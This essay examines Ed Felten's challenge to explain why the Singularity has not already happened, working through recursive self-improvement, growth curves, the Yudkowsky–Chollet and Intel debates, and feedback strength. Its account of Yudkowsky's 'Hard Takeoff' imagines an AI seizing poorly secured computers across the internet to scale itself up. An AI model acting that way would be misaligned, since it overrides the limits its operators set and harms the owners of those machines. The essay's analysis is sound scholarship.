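# Why the Singularity has not already happened: an objection to the theory and the possible answers

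## What Singularity theorists claim, and the objection that it should have happened by now

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a supposed future time when machine intelligence grows so fast that it changes human life beyond prediction. Most people who expect it rely on a single mechanism, *recursive self-improvement*, in which an improved system helps make the next improvement to itself or its successor. Building machines takes intelligence, so a machine with enough of it could build a more intelligent machine, which could then build one more intelligent still. In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten challenged the theory's proponents to explain why the Singularity had not already happened. The challenge has some force because engineers have used computers to build better computers for decades.

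The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper sometimes dated to 1966. Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often omit this condition when they quote him.

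The idea was already some years old. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, lists a 1951 remark by Alan Turing, who thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and a 1959 paper by Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the steps more concretely than in his famous paragraph. He proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. Adding a small percentage to the cost would produce "the baby Newton and better". The builders would then educate the machine, teach it how they had constructed it, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

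Good expected an explosive development in science from that point, and a note to the essay defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. That definition does not require infinite intelligence or growth that follows any particular curve. Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely.

### Linear, exponential and finite-time growth

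The name came later, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized it with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that this usually happens because the function goes to infinity. Vinge used the word more loosely for a point where existing models of the world stop working and "a new reality rules". Writers on the subject switch between the two meanings, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of growth.

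A quantity that grows from 1 to 2 in two years may be growing linearly or exponentially. If it grows linearly, it gains one half every year. If it grows exponentially, its gain is proportional to its size, so it doubles every two years for as long as the growth lasts. Exponential growth can be slow. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Felten, 2018) gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which takes about 70 years to double. Computing capacity, by the rule of thumb called Moore's Law, grew about 60% a year and doubled every 18 months. Over fifty years, that is 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. Both follow exponential curves, which have no point at which they take off, because each doubling takes as long as the one before.

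In a *finite-time singularity*, by contrast, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) quotes the standard illustration, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers with every two years of work, and that machines as intelligent as people then take over the research. The first doubling takes the machines two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and the next takes three months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

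With *I* for the quantity and *t* for the time in years, the three curves are *I* = 1 + *t*/2, *I* = 2^(*t*/2) and *I* = 4/(4 − *t*):

| Growth | Speed of growth | Start | 2 years | 3 years | 3.5 years | 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | constant | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.95 |
| Exponential | proportional to *I* | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Finite-time | proportional to *I*² | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 |

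For the first two years, the three curves are hard to tell apart by their totals. After that, the finite-time curve rises well above the other two, and at four years it is undefined.

Hardly anyone expects a real machine to follow such a curve to its end. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who defines a singularity strictly as infinite change in finite time, thinks the laws of physics will likely prevent one. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that growth could stop well short of infinity and still transform the world. Exponential growth, however, may be too slow to be called an "explosion". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the theory, calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty.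 He reports that most authors therefore have faster growth in mind.

Felten argued that such growth would be very strange, since virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially for long. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in a comment under the post. He pointed out that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and that growth is faster than exponential when its rate keeps rising. He agreed that no such trend can last indefinitely, but thought the open question was whether growth would reach 10% or 100% a year before it hit limits. Most people would count growth at those rates as a singularity.

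There is also no agreed unit of intelligence. As Felten explained in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), taking logarithms turns an exponentially growing measure into a linearly growing one, and exponentiating does the reverse. So a claim that machine intelligence "grows exponentially" depends on the scale, and somebody has to argue that the scale is the natural one. A reader, Sami Liedes, went further and held that intelligences can only be ranked in order, which would make the shape of any such graph meaningless. Felten conceded that this might be right for some tasks, but not for those with an obvious measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong. Taking logarithms does not remove a finite-time singularity, however. The logarithm of the last row of the table counts doublings, and that count still becomes infinite at four years. Good's definition of "explosive" mostly avoids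 the problem, because it compares the pace of science with its past pace and puts no number on intelligence.

### What later theorists changed

Good had written about a machine, but Vinge widened the argument to include four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the routes that extend people *intelligence amplification*, and thought they might well be easier than building an artificial mind from nothing. He also narrowed the argument by treating superhuman intelligence as essential. Without it, he wrote, even rapid technological progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

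The inventor Ray Kurzweil relies much more on history than Good does. The Stanford student project *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) summarizes his central argument as the claim that technology has closely followed an exponential curve so far, so we can project the curve forward. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with the machines and multiply their own intelligence, whereas in Good's version the machines leave people behind. Writers nevertheless commonly treat these ideas as one theory. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, for instance, presents "the Singularity" of Vinge and Kurzweil as a later name for Good's explosion. That is reasonable as a description of the event, but the grounds for expecting it differ. Kurzweil's argument depends on technology's past growth, while Good's would be just as strong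 if technology had stood still until 1960.

Yudkowsky's later work is more guarded than the 1996 argument from halving intervals. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recasts Good's claim as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a mind gains when it uses its added ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky treats this as an open problem, which is a weaker position than Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

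The philosopher David Chalmers analysed the argument in a 2010 article that Hutter calls the first comprehensive analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers argues in three steps. First, there will be machines of human-level intelligence. Second, if there are, machines of greater than human intelligence will follow soon afterwards. Third, if those exist, there will soon be machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters", and the article discusses the possible defeaters at length. Some are structural, such as diminishing returns, a limit to possible intelligence or a failure to take off, and others are practical, such as disasters or deliberate prevention. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is disinclination, meaning that people or machines could produce the explosion but choose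 not to. That may be a reasonable forecast, but it would be a poor explanation of why the Singularity has not already happened, because people have shown little reluctance to build faster computers.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses mainly on the speed of a takeoff. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years, and, according to Thorstad, argues that one or the other is highly likely. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. But Bostrom declines to say when a takeoff would begin, as even the critics at AI Myths acknowledge in *Superintelligence is coming soon*.

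### Six premises, and who holds them

"The Singularity theory" thus covers at least six separate claims, and few of its proponents hold all of them with equal confidence.

1. *Better designers make better designers.* Everyone above accepts this in some form. Good gets it almost from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and Felten does not dispute it. It is a weak claim by itself, since a designer could produce a successor that is better by a hair.

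2. *The gains do not shrink too fast.* This claim carries most of the weight. Good assumed it, Yudkowsky regards it as the thing to find out, and Chalmers counts its failure among the possible obstacles. Thorstad rejects it for want of evidence, and Felten, with an eye on the slow climb of chess programs, finds shrinking gains very plausible.

3. *A machine at or slightly above human level is enough to start the process.* Vinge had "little doubt" that machines more intelligent than people would come shortly after machines equal to them. Good is harder to place. The 1962 essay sets a low bar, an educated machine with the gifts of a Newton or somewhat more. The 1965 definition sets a very high one, a machine far better than every human at everything. The gap between those bars turns out to matter a good deal.

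4. *The process is quick.* Vinge imagined the human era over within a month or two of the decisive event, or a day or two. Good spoke of giant strides every month in medicine and other fields, and Chalmers says only "soon after". The writer Kevin Kelly, in *Thinkism*, brings out something this premise takes for granted, namely that more intelligence quickly solves scientific problems, and denies it. An editor of the volume in which Good's 1962 essay appeared had a similar worry, and added a note that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

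5. *It is near.* Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all gave dates, from 1978 to 2045. Bostrom did not, and nothing in the argument for an explosion depends on one.

6. *Technology has already been accelerating for a long time.* Kurzweil needs this premise. Vinge opens with it, and quotes a recollection that the mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of the "ever accelerating progress of technology". The economist Robin Hanson supplies the longest record, which Hutter reports: the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution.

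Good's intelligence explosion needs only the claims about better designers and lasting gains. The claim about human-level intelligence determines where the explosion starts, and the claim about speed determines how long it takes. The record of past acceleration is evidence rather than part of the mechanism, and it is also the premise that causes problems for proponents.

Some proponents claim less than Bostrom's models suggest. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), answering the computer scientist Drew McDermott, say that an intelligence explosion in their sense and Chalmers's requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Such an explosion could end after a finite number of steps, at a finite level of intelligence. But it would still have to happen, so Felten's question applies to it too.

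### Felten's challenge

Felten had been chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission and deputy chief technology officer at the White House, according to Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018). That article appeared on January 4, when the first two posts of his series were already out on *Freedom to Tinker*, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten described the series at the start as a workshop for a planned essay.

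*Singularity Skepticism 2* (2018) is mostly about whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion. Felten notes that the ten-billion-fold improvement in computing "has not fundamentally changed the nature of human existence", and puts the burden of proof on those who think that machine design would feed on itself strongly enough to explode. He ends by saying that the next post will take up another challenge for Singularity theorists, who "have to explain, consistently with their other claims, why the Singularity hasn't happened already."

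That sentence is all Felten published of the challenge. On January 8 he added a note saying that the next post would answer comments and say more about measuring intelligence, and that the other challenge would follow in "a subsequent post". *Singularity Skepticism 3* covered chess ratings. *Singularity Skepticism 4* (2018), published later that month, covered error rates and ended with a promise to discuss how different AI tasks connect. Felten's author page lists no fifth installment, and the later posts are about blockchain, a policy clinic, data-breach notices and a podcast.

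Felten returned to the subject in February 2018, in a lecture at the University of Toronto. According to Yau (2018), in *Princeton's Prof. Edward Felten gave the 2018 Grafstein Lecture*, he again doubted Good's intelligence explosion and put the burden of proof on those who say one is near. He proposed instead a "multiplicity", in which different systems overtake people at different tasks over decades. Yau reports nothing about why the explosion had not already happened. Felten seems never to have published that argument, so the version that follows is a reconstruction.

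### Three claims that cannot all be true

For "why not already?" to be a fair question, the thing that supposedly causes an explosion must have been at work for some time. So the objection comes down to three claims:

1. When people or machines apply intelligence to the improvement of intelligence, an explosion follows within a few decades.
2. People and machines have applied intelligence to the improvement of machine intelligence for many decades.
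3. No explosion has followed.

Any two of them rule out the one left over.

Proponents' own writings are good evidence that the work has been going on for decades. Good wrote in 1962 that improvements in computers and programming were greatly accelerating research on artificial intelligence, and that people could now change programs in minutes instead of weeks. In 1993 Vinge pointed to computer-aided design and to programs that do symbolic mathematics. He wrote that intelligence amplification was already "proceeding very naturally", mostly unnoticed by the people developing it. He even thought that hardware needed it to keep improving steadily. He thought that if engineers failed to automate increasingly complex design work, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

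In 2018 it seemed equally safe to say that no explosion had followed, but not everyone agreed. Michael Morehouse, a reader of Felten's third post, replied that the Singularity "already happened", that it began with Turing, and that people are living through its first few generations. Others still place any such break in the future. In the 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and names recursive self-improvement as a possible cause.

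That leaves the general claim that intelligence applied to intelligence explodes. A defender of Good can reply that he claimed only that an *ultraintelligent* machine would set off an explosion, and nobody has built one, so the past sixty years don't test his prediction. This is logically correct, but Good expected an explosion because a better designer can design a better designer, and that is also true below the level of ultraintelligence. An engineer with a good computer is a better designer of computers than the same engineer with a slide rule. If this loop has run for decades without exploding, the defender has to explain what would change once a machine became ultraintelligent.

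Every answer to the objection must deny or qualify at least one of the three claims. A proponent can say that self-improvement leads to an explosion only under certain conditions, or only after much longer than a few decades. Another answer is that computers' contributions so far may not count as intelligence improving intelligence, because people did the part that mattered. A proponent can also agree with Morehouse that the explosion is already here.

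Felten's wording also implies a test for the answers. Each must be consistent with the proponent's "other claims", so an answer fails if it contradicts something the same proponent says elsewhere. If Kurzweil gives a date and Bostrom refuses to, they disagree, but neither has contradicted himself.

One argument for the Singularity is that technology has been accelerating for centuries, because each generation of tools helps make the next, and that this trend points to an explosion. Someone who argues this way cannot consistently explain why the explosion has not come by saying that no machine can yet improve itself and so the process has not started. If the process is tools making better tools, it started centuries ago, and the lack of an explosion still needs explaining. If it starts only with self-improving machines, something else caused the centuries of acceleration, so they are no evidence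 of how much each improvement these machines make will speed up the next.

Vinge comes close to this position but does not quite hold it. He begins from the acceleration of technology and bases his date on the steady improvement of hardware, but he also remarks that when von Neumann spoke of acceleration, he was apparently still thinking of "normal progress". On that reading, Vinge can use the historical curve to estimate when machines will be powerful enough, but not to show that a runaway will follow, for which he has only the argument he took from Good.

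## Economies, companies and chip makers as self-improving systems

Felten's challenge needs only one example of self-improvement, the computers that help engineers build better computers. Other critics argue that many familiar systems use their own output to improve themselves, and that none of them has improved explosively. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, made this case in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded.

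In Chollet's examples of self-improving systems, better factory robots can make better factory robots, a larger empire has greater military means to expand further, and an investor with more money can make more money. He thought science was the closest comparison for a self-improving AI, because discoveries lead to better computers and instruments, which help scientists make further discoveries. He concluded that civilization has long been improving its own ability to solve problems, and that the arrival of "better brains" would not change the character of the process.

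Chollet explains the lack of an explosion by arguing that no part of such a system works alone. When one part improves, another becomes the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the speed of the whole. Growth also provokes reactions that hold it back. In practice, Chollet wrote, self-improving systems tend to grow linearly or along an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly for a while and then levels off. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* episode, he gave the example of a device that measures its own acceleration and fires its engine harder in proportion. It will not reach infinite speed, because air resistance will hold it to some top speed, and without the air some other limit would take over. Chollet called this an intuition about self-improving AI, not a proof. He does not rule out AI that improves itself, and has since founded a laboratory, Ndea, which according to The Decoder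 aims to build systems that improve through experience and speed up science.

In the interview, Chollet said that science consumes exponentially growing resources but produces only linear progress. He cited a survey in which experts rated the importance of discoveries from the past century or so, with no upward trend in the ratings. This account is hard to reconcile with his essay, which denies that any complex system in the real world can grow exponentially. If the resources that science consumes have grown exponentially, something has been producing them at that rate, most likely the economy, which science helps to improve. The claim of linear growth is therefore plausible at most for one output, the importance of discoveries, which, like intelligence, has no natural unit.

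However, the objection depends only on the absence of an explosion, not on growth being linear. A system that doubles at regular intervals for decades has not exploded in the sense most proponents mean.

### Companies that improve themselves

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, makes a more exact comparison in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He argues that corporations are entities with far greater than human intelligence, and that they are already working to increase it. His favorite example is the chip maker Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Intel then uses those processors, and better design software running on them, to make the next generation. This loop has helped drive Moore's Law, but the time each doubling takes seems to have stayed roughly constant.

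The example is a problem for the view that a machine slightly more intelligent than a person is enough to start an explosion, because Intel, with its staff and computers, is already far better at designing processors than any one person. Naam adds that the first machine to surpass a single human would still be far less capable than the organization that built it, especially if one counts everyone who contributed to the hardware. He imagines such a machine getting good job offers, not taking over the world. Someone who accepts Good's 1965 definition can reply that Intel does not surpass every human at every intellectual activity. But Intel's self-improvement loop depends on chip design, and the company has been superhuman at that for decades.

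*When Machines Improve Machines*, by Vinding, quotes a 2010 essay in which Naam describes how faster chips help Intel design the next ones, by letting it run more sophisticated simulations and letting its design software take over more of the engineers' work. Naam also noted that Google's revenue, staff and servers were all growing more slowly in percentage terms as the company got larger, and that most big technology companies had slowed in the same way. Vinding points out that even before computers, the most advanced tools of each period helped to make the next ones, and that designers already depend on programs for calculations no human could do. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, they would soon have to wait for hardware and energy. The question is then whether the whole economy can grow explosively. Vinding grants that economic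 growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

Robin Hanson reaches a similar position from economics. In Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he describes any corporation as "a superintelligence of sorts" that can improve itself, though not very fast. People already improve code, both by hand and with other code, and they use code to improve warehouses. Investors put their money where it buys the most improvement, until the next dollar earns about the same return everywhere. The growth we see comes from everyone doing this as well as they can. So a proponent of the Singularity has to explain what would make improvement suddenly much faster.

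That is a fair demand, but investors can only exploit existing opportunities that they know about. Equal returns across today's industries are good evidence that nobody is overlooking a cheap and obvious way to speed up progress. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a new kind of worker became available to every industry at once.

Hanson had earlier attacked the idea of intelligence itself, in *The Betterness Explosion*, a blog post of June 2011. He imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to improve their health, wealth, work habits and the theory itself, and is soon able to conquer the world. The story sounds silly because we have little reason to expect a single theory to cover everything we call better. Hanson thinks that "intelligence", as people use the word in stories about an explosion, means much the same as mental betterness. It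 is a bundle of useful abilities, and there is generally no quick way to improve them all unless something has been holding many of them back together, as when a drugged person recovers. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later version of the argument, in which Hanson compares brains to cities and economies and argues that the overall architecture of such complex systems matters less than "a mass of capable detail".

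Both texts are about what Hanson calls a *local* explosion, in which one machine and a small team overtake the rest of the world within days or months. The 2011 post expressly sets aside the possibility that the whole world will improve itself faster, as it has before. Hanson's argument therefore counts against Bostrom's fast takeoff more than against Good, who did not say that one machine would do it all. Large language models have also weakened the claim that broad improvement is so hard to achieve, because training a larger model on more data tends to improve its writing, programming and mathematics together. But developers needed enormous quantities of text and chips to do this, which is closer to Hanson's mass of detail than to a sudden insight into the nature of intelligence.

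### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky agrees that the world is full of self-improving systems, if the term covers any process with at least one positive feedback loop, but he replies that some loops are much faster than others. In a nuclear weapon, each split atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms, and this loop finishes before a person could react. Yudkowsky calls the fallacy in Chollet's argument "precedented, therefore harmless". The same reasoning would imply that society could cope with a supernova because it has coped with hydrogen bombs, which also release a great deal of heat.

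He also denies that self-improving systems grow linearly, and cites world GDP as a counterexample. An economy can only keep growing exponentially if every necessary input keeps up or people find a way to do without it. People often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why economic growth did not stop in the year 1200 for lack of wheat.

This refutes Chollet's wording but does little to weaken the objection. The world economy is a self-improving system that has doubled several times since the Industrial Revolution and got past one bottleneck after another, yet it still has not exploded. A proponent could reply that growth was far slower in earlier millennia and has sped up since, but Yudkowsky does not make that argument here.

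The comparison with neutrons is also limited, because their speed does not determine whether uranium explodes. In a lump too small to explode, neutrons travel just as fast as they do in a bomb, but each split atom causes fewer further atoms to split. The corresponding quantity for self-improvement is the *multiplication factor*, or *k*, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement sets off. The process grows if *k* is above 1. If *k* is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the process dies out, however quickly the rounds follow each other. Yudkowsky's contrast between the speed of transistors and that of human neurons is a reason to think that a machine's rounds would be short, but it does not show whether *k* would be above 1.

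Another part of the reply comes closer to an explanation. Chollet had written that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, and on the podcast he mentioned Einstein, who might have remained a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster and their computers stayed the same, progress would speed up about fiftyfold. If their computers became a thousand times faster and their brains did not, he would expect a factor of five at most. If he is right, one reason nothing has exploded so far is that engineers have spent decades speeding up the computers, which matter less, and have not been able to speed up the researchers at all. This explanation depends on his guesses, which nobody can test without a way to speed up a brain.

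Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. Human intelligence has not changed much, so on their terms the long improvement that Chollet describes is mostly an improvement in techne. A proponent can use this distinction to argue that there has never been a feedback loop in which intelligence increases itself. But this only relabels the improvement unless more intelligence would help research in a way that more techne has not.

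Yudkowsky answers the point about corporations by arguing that many human brains do not add up to one big one. In an online chess match, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players led by four chess masters, although the team had thousands of times as much brain tissue. Yudkowsky blames the low bandwidth of human speech. He concedes to Chollet that scientific progress looks roughly linear in recent history, but attributes this to human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", which he would not expect a single unified agent to do.

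The chess match is good evidence that adding people can be a poor substitute for adding skill, but it is a weaker model of Intel. A chess team has to agree on one move at a time, whereas engineers can divide a processor into parts and work on them side by side, and no lone genius could design and manufacture a modern chip. The remark about bureaucracies is an assertion. A unified machine could well avoid the waste of large organizations, but Chollet's other causes, such as costlier experiments, would still affect it.

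### Would Intel miss its computers?

Much of this depends on how strongly a chip maker relies on its own chips to make progress. The question came up in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI online. A commenter, Tim Tyler, had been arguing that Moore's Law was already a case of self-improvement because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky thought that using the product was not enough, and explained why with an example about money.

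Suppose someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays every year. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If they instead hold $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvest 80% of the interest, the holding compounds at 4% a year. Giving the person an extra $10,000 would distinguish the two cases. Their earnings will keep rising as a result if they habitually reinvest a large share of what they get, but the gift will make little lasting difference if they spend nearly all of it.

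Yudkowsky then applied the same test to Intel. He imagined its engineers working either with computers from 1998 or with computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers could use them but not learn how they were made. He guessed that neither change would much affect the pace of Moore's Law. A doubling that normally took eighteen months might take nineteen with the old machines and seventeen with the new ones. He reasoned that computing power was not the resource that limited Intel's research, and that the company probably spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories.

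By the usual rule of thumb, computing power doubles nearly seven times in ten years, which makes about a hundredfold difference. Yudkowsky was therefore guessing that a hundredfold change in the engineers' computing power would alter their pace by 5 or 6%. He added that he did not work at Intel and was open to correction from anyone who did.

A commenter named Jed had worked at Intel, including two years in process engineering, where he ran the AI lab. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong, and wrote that more computing power did lead to faster progress and that the multiplier was "not small". He expected the time needed for a design cycle to scale quite closely with computing power, so computers from ten years in the future would make the cycles hundreds of times faster. This fitted Intel's history, in which design cycles had stayed about the same length while the chips became hundreds of times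 more complex. Yudkowsky had suggested that engineers stuck with old computers could link many of them together. Jed answered that software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and much harder to change, and few people can do it.

The second half of his answer is more favorable to Yudkowsky. Besides designing the circuits, a chip maker has to develop the manufacturing process, which determines how small the transistors can be and so how many fit on a chip. Process development requires a lot of physical experimentation, much of which better computers would not speed up. Jed assumed for his estimate that they would not speed it up at all. On that assumption, future computers would not give Intel more transistors per chip. He expected its designers to use the extra computing power to try much more radical designs instead. With hundreds of times less power, they would have to be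 extremely conservative, and new designs would appear much more slowly. The whole curve would become steeper only if process development also depended on computing power, which he called "a very big 'if'".

An invented example shows how the two estimates can both be right. Suppose that a generation of chips takes nine months of design and nine months of factory work, with no overlap between the two. If design becomes a hundred times faster, the generation takes just over nine months, so the pace about doubles. If design becomes a hundred times slower, the generation takes around 76 years. Real engineers would respond by designing simpler chips, so the delay would be much shorter, but Intel could still depend heavily on its computers and gain only modestly from better ones. Testing whether the loop could run away therefore requires measuring what engineers gain from more computing power, rather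 than what they lose without it.

Jed's remark about design cycles also explains how the pace can stay constant despite strong feedback. If each generation of chips takes twice as much computation to design, and the engineers' computers are twice as fast, the design takes as long as before. Without the faster computers, it would have taken twice as long. On this account, the feedback mainly prevented a slowdown, much as Vinge had expected.

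If Yudkowsky's guess is right, Intel was never much of a self-improving system, and its failure to explode is unsurprising. But then something other than feedback must explain the steady exponential growth of computing. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel may spend whatever it takes to achieve a certain percentage improvement, because that is what its customers respond to. A proponent who accepts this cannot point to Moore's Law as the early part of an intelligence explosion. That does not hurt Yudkowsky's case, since he regarded Moore's Law as a red herring, but it would considerably weaken Kurzweil's. If Jed is right, the objection is stronger, because the feedback from computers to chip design was powerful and operated for decades, yet the doublings came no faster. A proponent could not then dismiss the loop as weak, and would have to explain why it only kept pace with the growing difficulty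 of the work.

Jed's account is the better evidence, because he had seen the work and Yudkowsky had not. Still, it is one person's rough estimate, and Jed said he could not give a firm opinion on process design. Hanson also pointed out in the same discussion that Yudkowsky had no clear line between a "tremendous" effect and a "fractional" one.

The same question now applies to AI companies, and there is better data to answer it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a report that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved twice as fast in the past year as before, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even so, the estimate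 suggests a far stronger dependence than the one Yudkowsky imagined at Intel. It does not establish a runaway, because we cannot tell from a single acceleration how much it will contribute to the next. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If "stronger" refers to the multiplication factor *k*, then *k* is now roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Naam adds that he could be wrong, as forecasters have often underestimated AI.

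### What a machine researcher would have to add

In 2008, after the Intel question, Yudkowsky described a case in which he thought the feedback would be strong. In this case the engineers are programs, copied from human brains and running on the chips they design, so they speed up as the chips do, as in his 1996 illustration. Chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast, whereas he had earlier guessed that the same chips would speed up human engineers by about 5%. Some bottlenecks would also shrink. If progress stalled for ten years of the engineers' own time while they looked for a breakthrough, and they were by then thinking a hundred times faster than people, the stall would last about five weeks in ordinary time.

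Yudkowsky did not regard this as a realistic forecast. He thought that better minds would matter more than faster ones, and the calculation assumes that robots and sensors speed up along with the thinking. The result depends heavily on that assumption, since Jed had named physical experimentation as the part of chip development that faster computers would not help. But the case does show a specific difference between Intel and a machine researcher, which is that the machine's products improve the researcher itself, while Intel's improve only its engineers' tools.

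A proponent who wants to dismiss the Intel example has to name some such difference. It might be speed of thought, the unity that Yudkowsky contrasts with bureaucracies, or the ability to copy knowledge from one mind to another, which he also mentions and which spares each new researcher decades of education. The proponent must then give reasons to think that the lack of this advantage has been holding research back, and that supplying it would do more than leave researchers waiting for factories and power stations, which is all Vinding expects. The advantage must also be something that machines have lacked until now. A program's ability to improve itself is not enough, because programmers have been writing self-improving programs for decades.

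## Programs that improved themselves and then stopped

Several programs have improved themselves for a time and then stopped. The simplest explanation is that each improvement led to too little further improvement. A proponent who accepts this can still hold that intelligence applied to intelligence will explode, but must add that this requires feedback above a certain strength, which no system has yet reached. The multiplication factor *k* measures the strength of the feedback.

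Suppose a program's first change to itself brings a gain *g*. That gain leads to a further gain of *gk*, which leads to another of *gk*², and so on, so the total is *S* = *g* + *gk* + *gk*² + *gk*³ + … Multiplying every term by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *kS* = *S* − *g*, and therefore *S* = *g*/(1 − *k*). This formula holds only when *k* is below 1, because at 1 or above the total grows without limit.

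In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky discussed the example of an optimizing compiler. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions for the machine, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program run faster. If programmers write such a compiler in the language it translates, it can compile itself into a faster version. But a compiler must not change what a program does, so the faster version finds the same optimizations as the slower one, only sooner. Running it on itself again therefore brings no further improvement, and *k* is zero in this case.

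Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a compiler with more possible optimizations than it has time to try. If it makes itself 20% faster, it can try 20% more of them in the same time. He assumed, unrealistically, that the extra searching pays off in proportion. The second pass then adds a fifth of the first gain, or 4 points, and the third adds a fifth of that. The compiler is 20% faster than the original after one pass, 24% after two and 24.8% after three, and it never gets past 0.2/(1 − 0.2), or 25%. Here *g* and *k* are both 0.2, but they need not be equal, since a program might make a huge first gain and stop at once, or make a tiny one that leads to many more.

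The table gives the total after a first gain of 1, counting that gain as the first round:

| *k* | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |

### The comparison with a nuclear pile

In *Hard Takeoff*, an essay from the same debate, Yudkowsky compares a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium. In a bigger pile, each neutron passes through more uranium and is more likely to split another atom, so at some size the pile goes from subcritical (*k* below 1) to supercritical (*k* above 1). Yudkowsky expected self-improvement, like a chain reaction, either to peter out or to run away (which he calls going "FOOM"). He thought steady, gentle growth was unlikely because it would require the returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

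He also described how an AI might cross the threshold without becoming any smarter. His imaginary AI is improving so slowly that it needs fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents many others. Each later improvement runs on far more hardware, so it does more to produce the next. He did not think this would work for a program with nothing worth scaling up.

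*Hard Takeoff* gives no figures for *k*, but figures from the first nuclear reactor make the threshold look less dramatic. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi brought the pile to a multiplication factor of 1.0006. Its radioactivity then doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes before Fermi shut it down.

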